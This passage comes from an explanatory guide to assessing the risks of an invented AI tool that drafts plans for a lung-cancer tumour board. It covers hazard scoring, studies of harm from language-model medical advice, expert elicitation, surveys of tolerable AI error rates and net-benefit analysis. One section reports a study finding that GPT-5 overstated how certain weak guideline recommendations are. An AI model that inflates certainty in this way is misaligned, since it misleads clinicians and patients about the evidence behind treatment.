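The cisplatin error and the missing test rank almost equally, although the missing test affects six times as many patients. Whether that ranking is right depends on how much worse kidney failure is than not getting the right drug, and nobody in the workshop has answered that question directly.

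For the outdated guideline, the average of three patients a year could also mislead. The board may catch all 30 errors if one member has read the new version, or miss all 30 if nobody has. Rangel and colleagues point out that none of the three scores reflects how many patients a single fault will affect or how long it will last, and suggest adding a fourth. This score matters more for a drafting tool than for a human drafter because the tool repeats the same mistake for every similar patient.

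### Scores for an automated radiotherapy planner

In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) applied the method to the Radiation Planning Assistant. This software, from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, outlines tumours and organs on a scan and plans the radiation dose. Medical physicists, software developers and quality engineers asked four language models to suggest failures that earlier expert panels had not listed. The models produced 190 suggestions. The team discarded duplicates and vague or irrelevant suggestions, then scored the remaining 79 itself.

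The three highest-scoring risks all involved confusion over who was responsible for checking. The highest was that a user would skip the quality checks, believing the software had already done them. The team scored this 8 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 9 for detectability, which multiply to 360. The next two were that staff would leave the checking to one another without saying so (256) and that a clinic would assign nobody to check the outlines (192). Two groups of users in South Africa replied that their physicists check each plan and their oncologists review it again, but they agreed that believing "the RPA has already checked everything" could make people complacent. A tumour board is at least as exposed to this failure, because each of a dozen specialists can assume that another has read the draft closely.

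The language models also scored the failures. The product of their scores averaged 110, against 36 for the experts, mainly because the models rated harms as more severe and failures as harder to detect. The experts know the software and its users, so their ranking is the better guide, but the comparison included no record of actual incidents to show whose scores were more accurate.

### What multiplication hides

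Some of the rankings in that study look odd. An error that let someone other than an oncologist accept a prescription had a severity of 9 but a product of only 90. It ranked below biased outlines for some ethnic groups, which had a severity of 5 and a product of 105.

Suppose the invented tool drafts a plan from another patient's record. The mistake could kill, but it is rare and members would almost always notice it, so the workshop scores it 10 × 2 × 2 = 40. A draft that asks for an unnecessary repeat scan, delaying treatment by a week, scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so the board would deal with that mistake first.

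The scores are ordinal, meaning they rank failures without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is two and a half times as bad. The other two scales are closer to logarithmic, as Huq and colleagues acknowledge, so each extra point can stand for a large jump in frequency. By their percentages, the mix-up would reach 1 patient in 2.5 million and the needless scan 1 in 100,000, or 25 times as many. Ranking the scan higher makes sense only if a possible death is less than 25 times as bad as a week's delay. Few people on the board would agree to that if asked, but they can multiply the scores without considering the comparison.

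The usual fix is a separate rule for severe harm. The task group sorted its list once by product and once by severity. It marked the failures with the highest products, roughly the top fifth to a quarter, and every failure with a severity of 8 or more, however small its product. Under this rule, both the mixed-up record and the cisplatin error need attention. The severity cut-off is a judgement, and among the studies in Hindmarsh and colleagues' review that used such a rule, it ranged from any score above 3 to only a score of 10.

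Instead of multiplying the scores, car manufacturers now use a table that assigns each combination a high, medium or low priority, giving severity the most weight and detectability the least. When the Ontario physicists tried both methods on their 63 failures, the older one, with its severity rule, selected 30. The table selected seven of those 30. Rangel and colleagues consider the shorter list clearer and quicker to produce. But 16 of the failures that the table rated low had a severity of 8 or 9, including a collision between the machine and a patient. The table's results also depended on how the physicists combined their scores. It selected eight failures when they used averages and 38 when they used the worst score anyone had given. A board worried about rare fatal errors should keep the plain severity rule, even if it means a longer list.

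Detectability is probably the least reliable score, whichever method a board uses. The Ontario physicists disagreed about it more than about severity or occurrence, even after discussion, partly because their centres worked in different ways. Hindmarsh and colleagues advise against borrowing another hospital's scores for the same reason. An oncologist can judge fairly well how badly cisplatin could injure a patient with weak kidneys, but her estimate of how often her colleagues would notice the error is closer to a guess.

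### Safeguards that do not need another reader

Published workshops most often recommend new procedures, more checks and more training. Hindmarsh and colleagues found that these measures tended to increase a department's workload, and that very few studies proposed redesigning a process to remove the source of an error. None discussed dropping checks aimed at low-ranking failures. A board already short of time cannot take on many more checks.

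When several serious failures cluster at one step, the task group advises redesigning that step before adding controls. The invented tool could be designed to draft a cisplatin recommendation only if it has found a recent kidney result. Its copy of the guideline could have an expiry date, after which the tool stops drafting until someone confirms the version. Every summary could also have a fixed line for the EGFR result, which would take almost no time to read and would show a missing test as "not found". A hospital usually has to ask the manufacturer for such changes, preferably before it signs the contract. It also should not rely on any single change, because Huq and colleagues caution that when one check protects a whole process, the patient has no protection if that check fails.

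### Grading wrong advice and missing advice together

The task group wrote its severity scale for radiation doses. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues devised one for medical advice in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) and used it to test AI systems, most recently in mid-2026. Their 100 cases came from written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. The cases covered ten specialties but not oncology, although one allergy question concerned a woman with advanced melanoma who had reacted severely to her immunotherapy.

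For each case, the researchers listed actions that a doctor or an AI system might plausibly recommend, 4,249 in total. A panel of 29 physicians rated them from 1 to 9, with three physicians rating each action independently. Scores of 7 to 9 meant the doctor should take the action, scores of 1 to 3 meant the doctor should not, and scores in between meant the balance was uncertain. The further a score was from the midpoint, the more severe a mistake would be. Omitting an action rated 9 could cause severe harm, and so could taking one rated 1. An error counted as severe only if all three raters judged it severe.

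On this scale, a missing test scores as badly as a wrong drug if the consequences are equally bad. The raters also agreed well, with their three scores falling within a three-point range 95.5% of the time for actions they considered clearly right or clearly wrong. Specialists can evidently grade harm consistently when asked about a specific action for a specific patient, so workshop questions should take that form.

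The study's main results cover 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. In the melanoma case, though, the weaker of two sample answers erred by recommending an action. It advised doctors to give the next infusion with extra precautions, while the stronger answer advised them to withhold it and contact the patient's oncologist.

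The share of omissions may be somewhat inflated, because the automatic grader often counted implied advice as missing. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model might not have treated as part of the question. The figure may not hold for lung cancer drafts either. Still, it is a good reason for a workshop to spend as much time on what a draft might leave out as on what it might get wrong, especially since a missing test is harder for a reader to notice than a wrong drug. The radiotherapy scale gives every failure that occurs in more than 5% of cases an occurrence score of 10, so if error rates are near the top of that range, a board might need to redraw the scale to distinguish the most common hazards.

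Wu and colleagues also scored a policy of doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the language models. Doing nothing is a fair comparison for a patient who would otherwise wait months for a specialist. But a tumour board's patients will get a plan either way, so for them the tool should be compared with the plan the board would have made without it.

In its overall scores, the study counted a moderate harm as 8 mild harms and a severe harm as 24. The researchers chose these weights because they kept the ranking of the models stable. They did not ask the panel or any patients how many mild harms would be as bad as one severe harm.

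### Certainty that the guideline did not claim

A draft can also name the right treatment but mislead the board about how certain that recommendation is. Guideline panels usually grade a recommendation as strong or weak and grade the evidence behind it separately. When a recommendation is weak, a doctor and patient may choose a different option.

Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, tested whether a language model preserves these grades. They wrote a short case for each of the 59 recommendations in four European guidelines, which covered subjects such as removing bowel polyps and follow-up after colorectal cancer. They asked GPT-5 for the most appropriate management in each case. Three experts judged whether each answer's content matched the guideline, and whether its wording matched the strength of the recommendation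 and the quality of the evidence.

The content of the model's answers matched the guideline in 54 of 59 cases, but the wording matched in only 44. The wording was right in 38 of 44 answers about strong recommendations and 5 of 15 about weak ones. A typical error was writing "should" where the guideline panel had been tentative. When the researchers told the model to consider the strength of each recommendation and the evidence behind it, and to adjust its wording accordingly, the number of answers with the right wording rose from 44 to 56.

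The study tested one model once on each question, and the experts knew the correct grade when they judged the wording. Fifteen weak recommendations are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but the difference between 5 of 15 and 38 of 44 is too large to attribute to chance.

A workshop can easily miss this hazard because the draft contains no factual mistake about the treatment. Suppose the invented tool writes that an 84-year-old woman "should receive" chemotherapy after surgery, when the guideline only weakly recommends it. A board with three minutes may not question the wording, and she may go through months of treatment that she would have declined if she had known how uncertain the benefit was. Better instructions to the model would help, but printing the guideline's own grade beside each recommendation would be safer, because the board could see the uncertainty even if the model's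 wording concealed it.

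## Asking clinicians how much error is tolerable

The hazard workshop gave the invented lung cancer board a ranked list of dangers but set no limit on any of them. The board still has to agree on a rule for whether the tool may send some patients to a standard plan without a full discussion. It also has to estimate how often its members would overlook a wrong draft, and make a value judgement about how much worse kidney failure is than going without the right drug. Each task needs its own method of elicitation, a structured way of obtaining people's estimates or value judgements in a form that others can use and check.

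### Nine ratings with a median of 7

Researchers often use the Delphi process, the repeated rating used for ESMO's guidance on language models, to find out whether people agree on a rule. Panel members rate statements anonymously and see a summary of everyone's ratings before each new round. The process dates from American military research in the 1950s. Anonymity helps to stop stronger personalities from dominating, as Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues explain in *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* (2026). The process suits a statement such as "every draft must show the kidney result it used", where a specialist nurse's objection should count as much as a professor's.

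The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, which American researchers developed in the 1980s, deals with narrower clinical situations. A panel, typically of nine, reads a review of the evidence and scores an action in each situation from 1, where its harms far outweigh its benefits, to 9, where its benefits far outweigh its harms. Members score once alone and again after meeting to discuss their differences. Nobody presses them to agree, because disagreement counts as a result worth reporting.

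Suppose nine members of the invented board rate this rule: "A patient with a small tumour and no enlarged lymph nodes may go on the standard plan without a full discussion." Their second scores are 2, 3, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9. The median is 7, and a median of 7 or more normally means that the panel considers the action appropriate. But three members thought the rule harmful and scored it between 1 and 3. In a panel of nine, the method counts three or more ratings at each end of the scale as disagreement and classes the rule as uncertain, whatever the median.

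The board's next step should depend on why the three objected. If they objected because lymph nodes can look normal on a CT scan and still contain cancer, the board could limit the rule to patients who have also had a PET scan, which is better at showing active cancer, and rate it again. If they think every patient deserves a discussion, another round of rating would only pressure them to give in.

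Even when clinicians agree strongly, they may not set a limit on error. The EU-funded INCISIVE project aimed to build AI tools for imaging breast, lung, colorectal and prostate cancer. *Artificial Intelligence for Optimizing Cancer Imaging* (2024) reports that the project consulted prospective users in four online workshops in August and September 2021, one for each cancer, with four health professionals in each. Twelve professionals also completed a Delphi study with four questionnaires, in which they listed desirable features and likely barriers, checked the lists, chose the most important items and ranked them.

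The panel began with 20 features and kept 11. It ranked the ability to classify a growth as benign or malignant first, and suggesting a course of action while leaving the final decision to the clinician fourth. Of the ten barriers, it ranked a lack of resources first and having to enter too much data second. The researchers measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that everyone gave the same ranking, and counted 0.7 as strong. The panel reached 0.741 for features and 0.705 for barriers.

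None of this establishes how many cancers the software may call benign. The researchers acknowledge that they did not consider what would count as success. The rankings also depended on the question. Workshop participants thought that showing all of a patient's tests on one screen would make tumour board meetings much easier, but the Delphi panel, which ranked features for the whole toolbox, put a comprehensive patient profile tenth out of 11. A tumour board that used the Delphi ranking could drop a feature that its members would have wanted most.

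### Estimating how many wrong drafts will get past

Testing board members is the best way to learn how often they overlook a wrong draft. But the hospital may first have to decide whether the tool is worth a trial and how large the trial should be. To decide, it needs experts' estimate of how often members would overlook a wrong draft, preferably with a range that shows how unsure the experts are.

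The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which British statisticians developed, uses discussion to produce a single probability curve. Each expert first independently writes down a plausible range and a middle estimate. A facilitator turns the answers into probability curves and shows them to the group. An oncologist might expect care team members to miss 5 to 15 of every 100 seriously wrong drafts, while a nurse expects 20 to 60 because she has watched them answer messages during meetings. After the experts explain their reasoning, the group agrees on the curve that a rational, impartial observer would draw after listening to them. The oncologist may have learned something from the nurse, but she may also have pressed her to lower her estimate, so the result depends on a good facilitator.

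The mathematician Roger Cooke devised an alternative called the classical model, which does not require the experts to agree. It tests them on questions whose answers the organisers already know, such as "Of 200 chest scans at another hospital, how many did a second radiologist report differently?" For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. These should be chosen so that the expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true answer is below the low figure, a 5% chance that it is above the high one, and an even chance that it is above or below the middle one.

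On a ten-question test, about nine of the true answers should fall within a well-calibrated expert's ranges, with roughly half of those above the expert's middle estimates and half below. The table shows three invented experts who took such a test and then estimated how many of every 100 seriously wrong drafts the board would miss.

| Invented expert | True answers below range | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above range | Calibration score | Weight | Estimated drafts missed per 100 |
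|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.0005 | under 0.01 | 5 |
| Radiologist | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 30 |
| Nurse | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 25 |

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. An expert's weight in Cooke's method is this score multiplied by a second one, which is higher for narrower ranges. The table assumes that all three experts had the same second score. Six of the ten true answers fell outside the surgeon's ranges, so the surgeon's opinion gets almost no weight.

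The three estimates average 20 missed drafts per 100 with equal weights and about 29 with the performance weights in the table. The full method combines the experts' whole ranges, but the middle estimates show the direction of the change. If the tool produced ten seriously wrong drafts a year, the board would expect to miss two with equal weights and about three with performance weights.

Researchers still dispute whether this weighting improves estimates. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke reanalysed 33 studies that had used the method. They set the weights with 80% of each study's test questions and scored the pooled estimates on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combined calibration with the narrowness of the ranges. They did worse than equal weights on calibration alone, so the advantage came from narrower ranges. Robert Clemen, a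 decision analyst, had argued in 2008 from a smaller set of studies that performance weights had no reliable advantage on questions that weren't used to set them.

A critic might worry that one answer can change an expert's weight too much. In the invented test, the true answer fell outside the nurse's ranges only one more time than it fell outside the radiologist's, yet she received about a third of the radiologist's weight. An expert who is good at guessing how often radiologists disagree also may not be good at guessing how carefully tired colleagues read a draft. A board that can find only a few relevant test questions would do better to weight its experts equally or use SHELF. Whichever method it chooses, it should replace the estimate once it has counted real misses.

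### Nineteen needless discussions

The board still has to make a value judgment about how to weigh harms of different kinds. Suppose the tool estimates the probability that each patient needs a full discussion. Every clinician would hold the discussion if the probability were high enough and skip it if the probability were low enough. The threshold probability lies in between, where a clinician is indifferent between holding the discussion and skipping it.

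This threshold shows how the clinician weighs the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a case needs discussion, *M* the harm of missing a discussion that was needed, and *N* the cost of holding one that was not. Skipping the discussion costs *p* × *M* on average, and holding it costs (1 − *p*) × *N*. At the threshold the two are equal, so

*M* / *N* = (1 − *p*) / *p*.

If a clinician's threshold is 5%, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.05, or 19. This means she regards a missed discussion as 19 times as bad as a needless one, and would accept up to 19 needless discussions to catch one that was needed. At four and a half minutes per case, those 20 discussions would fill one of the board's 90-minute meetings. At a threshold of 1%, she would accept up to 99 needless discussions for one needed one, which together would fill five meetings. At 20%, she would accept up to four needless discussions.

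Few people have a threshold probability in mind, so it is often easier to ask how many needless discussions they would accept for each useful one and calculate the threshold from the answer. Someone who would accept nine has a threshold of 1 in 10. Asking both ways is a useful check. If a member names a threshold of 1% but would accept no more than 20 needless discussions, the two answers differ about fivefold, and the facilitator should ask her to reconsider them. Testers can then use the same odds to calculate net benefit, a measure that weighs a tool's correct alerts against its false ones.

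The standard gamble can compare harms that have no common unit. An interviewer asks someone to imagine living with kidney failure, then offers an imaginary treatment that will either restore full health or kill immediately. The interviewer varies the treatment's risk of death until the person cannot choose between accepting and refusing it. If that happens at a risk of 30%, kidney failure counts as a loss of 0.30 on a scale where death counts as 1.

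The invented workshop avoided this comparison. Suppose its members would accept a 30% risk of death to avoid kidney failure, and a 10% risk to avoid going without the right cancer drug. The workshop had estimated that the cisplatin error would reach one patient a year and the missing EGFR test six. If every affected patient suffered the harm, the yearly losses would be 0.30 for the cisplatin error and 0.60 for the missing test. The missing test would do twice as much damage, even though the members consider kidney failure three times as bad as going without the right drug. The workshop's multiplied scores had ranked the cisplatin error slightly higher, which would be right only if kidney failure were more than six times as bad.

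The answers depend on who takes part. Some people refuse any risk of death, however bad the alternative. People who live with a condition often rate it less harshly than those who only imagine it, so a board of doctors could overestimate the harm of kidney failure.

In a discrete choice experiment, participants make more familiar decisions. They choose repeatedly between hypothetical options that have the same features at different levels, such as two scans that differ in how many cancers they find and how many false alarms they raise. Researchers infer from these choices how much of one benefit people will give up for another. *Colorectal cancer screening preferences among physicians and individuals at average risk* describes an American discrete choice experiment in which participants first received training in what the accuracy rates meant and took quizzes with feedback.

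That training matters because percentages can hide the size of a trade-off. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, 75 patients and 50 professionals chose between a standard CT scan of the bowel and an enhanced one. The enhanced scan raised the share of cancers found by 10 percentage points but gave more healthy people false alarms. The median participant would accept this even if the share of healthy people correctly cleared fell by 45 points. The researchers assumed that 2 in 1,000 people had cancer, so this meant accepting 2,250 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found.

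By the odds rule, accepting 2,250 false alarms to find one cancer implies a threshold of about 0.04%. The same research group's *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* cites a figure of 500 false alarms for mammography, which implies a threshold of about 0.2%. Both results suggest that people will accept many false alarms to find a cancer. But a trade of 10 points for 45 looks much smaller than a trade of one cancer for 2,250 false alarms, and some participants might have chosen differently if they had seen only the second version. A quarter of the participants analysed would not trade at all in the cancer scenario, so no exchange rate describes their preferences.

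### Error rates that people would accept from AI

Researchers who study acceptable errors in AI have more often asked people directly. The best sample comes from *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues, 2026), a Swedish survey sent to 500 randomly chosen physicians and 500 randomly chosen adults. About 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied. In a scenario about chest pain, respondents learned that a nurse correctly refers 84 of every 100 patients with a true emergency, then gave the largest number that an AI system should be allowed to miss. The physicians would allow 5 misses, compared with the nurse's 16, and the public would allow none.

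Both groups also wanted fewer needless referrals. Of every 100 patients who did not need a referral, they would accept at most 50 being referred, compared with the nurse's 66. The questionnaire let people demand improvement on both measures, so their answers don't show which improvement they would give up if they had to choose. In the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, Arvidsson points out that an AI could catch every serious case simply by labelling all patients as ill. The other scenarios covered sore throats and ECGs, so the survey gives no figure for radiology or oncology.

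A smaller survey comes from radiology, though not from cancer care. A Copenhagen hospital had introduced software that grades arthritis in knee X-rays, and it misclassified the very first patient. The team realised that it had never decided how often the software could be wrong. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues asked staff at a morning conference about acceptable error rates and reported the answers in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (2023). The audience, which included secretaries and administrators as well as radiologists and radiographers, would on average accept mistakes in 11.3% of reports by humans and 6.8% of reports by AI.

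These averages cover 44 people. The researchers excluded a 45th, who would have tolerated errors in 30% of human reports and 80% of AI reports. Including that person would raise the averages to about 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI, which narrows the difference but doesn't eliminate it. The hospital staff's limit for AI was also lower than the actual error rates found in earlier research, which were 13% for the software and 10% to 14% for human readers.

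Researchers have rarely asked oncologists how much error they would tolerate. *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* (Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) drew 632 complete replies in 2019 from eye specialists, dermatologists, radiologists and radiation oncologists in Australia and New Zealand. Of the respondents, 80.1% wanted AI that supports diagnosis to outperform the average specialist, and 64.1% wanted the same of AI used for screening. Only 31 were radiation oncologists, compared with 199 radiologists. The two groups gave similar answers, but the sample of radiation oncologists was too small to rule out a real difference, and the survey did not cover treatment drafts.

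Two other surveys come closer to the work of a tumour board. Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, surveyed 122 Australian dermatologists. Of these, 52% wanted software that supports a dermatologist's diagnosis to be at least as accurate as the best dermatologist, and about 38% wanted the same accuracy when non-specialists use software to screen for melanoma. German surgeons surveyed in *The use and future perspective of Artificial Intelligence* also set a stricter standard for AI that supports treatment decisions, such as whether to operate or which drug to use, than for AI that screens for disease.

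The acceptable error rate depends on what would happen without the tool. Specialists may reasonably see no point in a tool that knows less than they do, while a nurse without a dermatologist nearby could benefit from one of only average skill. However, a specialist can reject a poor suggestion, whereas the nurse may have nobody to consult about it. The invented board could still use a draft slightly worse than its members' own plans as a summary to correct, but it would be dangerous to skip the discussion because of it.

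Patients and the public have told researchers how much error they would tolerate and why. For *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, researchers interviewed Swedish women about software that looks for breast cancer. The women were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from AI, because they expected people to make mistakes and technology to work. Two of them made a stronger argument, that a radiologist might miss a few cancers on a bad day but software repeats its mistakes. This argument also applies to the invented tool's outdated guideline, and it justifies a stricter limit on repeated errors even if the average rate is the same.

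*Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, by Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, argues for the opposite policy in a debate that has mostly been about how transparent AI must be. A similar case can be made for lower standards of accuracy. Lenskjold and colleagues ask whether slightly less accurate software might be worth having if it freed scarce radiologists for harder scans. For a tumour board, whose patients get a plan either way, the argument works only if the hospital can show that the time saved benefits other patients.

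People's preference for human error over AI error may also be weaker than direct questions suggest. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients with an eye disease ranked packages of features for a service that decides on further treatment. The error rate and the presence of a second checker mattered far more to them than whether a human or AI made the decision, and they had almost no preference between a human and an AI checker. The study covered eye care, not cancer care, but it suggests that people weighing several features at once care mainly about how often the service is wrong.

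Clinicians may also change their minds once they have used a tool. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* concerns an NHS trial of a system that prioritised suspicious chest X-rays, partly to find lung cancer sooner. Before the trial, radiologists and radiographers expected to accept some oversensitivity, and they preferred false alarms to missed cases. Afterwards, they reported that the software was too sensitive, and few found this acceptable. If members of the hypothetical board say on a questionnaire that they would accept 19 needless discussions, the hospital should ask them again after they have held such discussions for a month.

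### Answers that the question produced

In the Danish survey, everyone gave an error limit for humans before giving one for AI. Judging their colleagues first may have affected how staff judged the software, because people can adjust too little from an initial figure, an effect called anchoring. The Swedish respondents saw the nurse's 84 out of 100 before choosing their own figure. They needed some information about current care, but a less accurate nurse might have led them to accept a less accurate AI. A board can check for anchoring by giving half its members one starting figure and the other half a different one. If the answers follow the starting figures, the board has learned little about its members' values.

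Wording can also skew the answers. The Danish staff answered the question "How often may AI models make mistakes when reporting on knee osteoarthritis?", which mentions no benefit that might justify the risk. If the invented board's hospital asked how many errors members would accept "in return for 22 minutes on every difficult case", it would push them toward accepting more errors. A fairer question would describe both the errors and the time saved, and would give the error rate as both 3 wrong drafts in 100 and 97 right ones.

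The way a panel is recruited can bias its answers. The INCISIVE researchers accepted only professionals with no previous involvement in the project, but the project's own partners nominated them. People chosen this way may be keener on AI than their colleagues. Low response rates create a similar problem, although the direction of the bias is harder to guess. Only 5.1% of the radiology college's members completed the survey by Scheetz and colleagues, and both enthusiasts and worried specialists had reason to respond. In the invented hospital, the consultants who asked for the tool should not choose the panel, and the report should list who declined to join.

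Organisers can also choose the definition of consensus after seeing the ratings. Six of the invented board's nine members, or 67%, gave the standard-plan rule a score of 7 or more. The rule would pass if the hospital required 60% and fail if it required 75%. Pantanowitz and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that most Delphi studies had no formal criterion, although the majority still declared a consensus. A simple safeguard is for the hospital to write down the criterion, and what it will do if the panel doesn't meet it, before sending out the first questionnaire.

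Pantanowitz and colleagues tested a panel of language models, which would be quicker to convene than a panel of doctors. In mid-2024 they gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 the 180 questions about the future of AI in pathology that 24 experts had answered in an earlier Delphi study. They asked each model every question five times at each of three settings for randomness. Agreement on a question meant that the middle half of the ratings spanned no more than one point on a seven-point scale. The experts had agreed on 78.3% of the questions. The models' repeated answers agreed on 83% to 100%, depending on the model and setting.

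This agreement is weak evidence that the models were right. Five answers from one model are like five answers from one person, and the lowest randomness setting is designed to make a model repeat its answers. At that setting, Llama 3's answers agreed with each other on all 180 questions, but its ratings differed significantly from the experts' on 46.1% of them. Significant differences between the models' and experts' ratings were less common at higher randomness settings. The researchers suggest that the models had come closer to human judgement, but more scattered answers also make a real difference harder to detect with only five ratings.

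The researchers warn against treating the models' consistency as a sign of validity, and they note that the models may have seen the original study during training. They suggest that AI panels could complement human ones. Newer models might well match experts' forecasts more closely. Even then, a hospital using an AI panel to set an error limit could miss disagreements among experts. Depending on the model and setting, the models settled on an answer to 33 to 39 of the questions that had divided the experts. If an AI panel had rated the invented board's standard-plan rule, all five answers might have been 7, and the hospital would not have heard the three objections.

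### Patients who would choose a different limit

Even a well-run panel of clinicians can give the hospital the wrong values if it answers on patients' behalf. In the CT experiment, the median patient would accept a fall of up to 85 percentage points in the share of healthy people correctly cleared in order to find more cancers, while the median professional would accept 25. If 2 in every 1,000 people have cancer, those limits allow about 4,250 and 1,250 extra false alarms, respectively, for each extra cancer found. The Swedish public also wanted fewer missed emergencies than the physicians did. In both cases, a limit set by professionals alone would have allowed more missed disease than patients or the public wanted.

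Developers largely choose the performance targets for medical AI, and it is often unclear how far they consider users' preferences, according to *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*. Consulting more people will not end disagreement over these targets. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of earlier interviews and similar research, found that every group considered high accuracy essential but that they disagreed on the lowest acceptable level. *Patients' Attitudes and Beliefs Toward Artificial Intelligence Use in Cancer Care* found that most patients with cancer were receptive to AI, but nearly half had concerns about harms such as medical errors and the loss of human contact.

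A patient's answer should not automatically override a clinician's, because the patient doesn't always bear the burden of a false alarm. A false alarm from a bowel scan mostly burdens the person who then needs another test, but a needless discussion at a tumour board takes time from the other patients on the list. Suppose patients on the invented board's panel choose a threshold of 1% and its clinicians choose 5%. The patients may be weighing a missed treatment correctly, or they may not know that 99 needless discussions would fill almost five meetings. The clinicians may be trying to save time for other patients or for themselves.

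Averaging the two thresholds would hide this difference. The hospital should show both groups the same consequences, in missed patients and minutes of discussion, and ask them again. If they still disagree, its managers should publish both figures and explain why they chose their limit. The hospital should rely on the clinicians' evidence about what is likely to happen to a patient who misses a discussion, but patients have the better claim to judge how bad that would be.

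The choice of patients also matters. In the macular disease study, participants with more education tolerated more risk. If the invented hospital recruits two retired professionals because they are used to committee meetings, it may record that patients accepted a limit that most people on its lung cancer list would find too loose.

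## Turning clinicians' answers into test thresholds

Once clinicians have said how many needless discussions they would accept to catch one that was needed, testers can use the answer to choose between tools. Suppose two manufacturers each offer a version of the invented lung cancer board software, which marks each case for full discussion or a standard plan. Of the board's 1,000 cases a year, 100 need a full discussion. Tool A marks 95 of those for full discussion, along with 400 cases that don't need one. Tool B marks 85 of them and only 150 others. Tool A misses 10 fewer patients but causes 250 more needless discussions, about 19 hours of meetings at four and a half minutes each.

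### Net benefit at 5% and at 2%

Net benefit puts the patients found and the discussions wasted on one scale:

net benefit = (true positives / *n*) − (false positives / *n*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

Here *n* is the number of cases, *p* is the threshold probability, a true positive is a marked case that needed discussion, and a false positive is a marked case that did not. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare the formula with a wine importer's profit. The importer earns dollars and spends euros, so she needs an exchange rate to subtract one from the other. In the formula, the threshold sets the exchange rate, so at 5% each false positive counts as 1/19 of a true positive.

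At a 5% threshold, the net benefit is 0.095 − 0.400 × 1/19 = 0.074 for tool A and 0.085 − 0.150 × 1/19 = 0.077 for tool B, so B is better. At 2%, the exchange rate falls to 1/49, so needless discussions count for less and A is better.

| Invented policy | Needed discussions held | Needless discussions held | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 95 | 400 | 0.074 | 0.087 |
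| Tool B | 85 | 150 | 0.077 | 0.082 |
| Discuss every case | 100 | 900 | 0.053 | 0.082 |
| Discuss no case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient. A net benefit of 0.077 is equivalent to finding 77 patients who need discussion in every 1,000 cases, with no unnecessary discussions.

The two tools are equally good when finding 10 extra patients is worth exactly 250 extra needless discussions, or 25 per patient. That corresponds to a threshold of 1/26, about 3.8%. Engineers can't determine which tool the hospital should buy from the counts in the table alone, however precise, because the answer depends on whether the threshold is above or below 3.8%. If the board's clinicians choose 5% and its patients choose 1%, the clinicians should prefer tool B and the patients tool A, though at 1% tool A is only slightly better than discussing every patient.

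The board now discusses every case. Vickers and colleagues recommend counting the interventions avoided in that situation, which here are board discussions. Tool B correctly gives 750 patients a standard plan and wrongly gives one to 15. At a 5% threshold, each miss cancels 19 of the discussions saved, which leaves 750 − 15 × 19 = 465. Using the tool would be equivalent to sparing the board 465 needless discussions a year without missing anyone. At a 2% threshold, each miss cancels 49, so the same tool saves the equivalent of only 15 discussions a year, which would hardly justify installing it.

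A hospital has to choose its threshold before it sees these results. Vickers and colleagues describe the common mistake of finding the thresholds at which a model does best and then advising doctors to use them. The right order is to agree on a reasonable range first and then check whether the model is best across it. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* follows this order. It fixed a range of 5% to 30% in advance for sending a cell sample to an expert, which means treating a missed cancer as about 2.3 to 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. If the invented board considered anything from 2% to 5% reasonable, neither tool would be best across the whole range, and the board would have to narrow it or accept that the case for either tool was unproven.

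Some tools give a probability instead of a mark, and that probability has to be right. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every prediction of a cancer model by ten. The model would still rank patients correctly, but a man with a 40% risk would be told 4% and might decline a biopsy. In a study they cite, a prostate cancer model had a lower net benefit than doing a biopsy on every man with a raised blood test, because it underestimated the risk.

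They also argue that a decision-maker should choose the option with the highest expected benefit even if the difference is not statistically significant, just as a commuter would take the bus route with the shorter average time. This is sound advice when one of the two options must be chosen now, but the hospital can also keep discussing every case while it gathers more evidence. At 5%, tool B's advantage is about 3 patients per 1,000, but with only 100 cases that needed discussion, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 91%. An error of that size could reverse the result, so a confidence interval is useful here because it shows whether waiting is worthwhile.

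Net benefit also gives every missed discussion the same weight, whether the patient lost a chance of a cure or got a second-best painkiller. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* extends the method to outcomes with more than two categories, but clinicians must then make more value judgements.

### Two cut-offs and the cases between them

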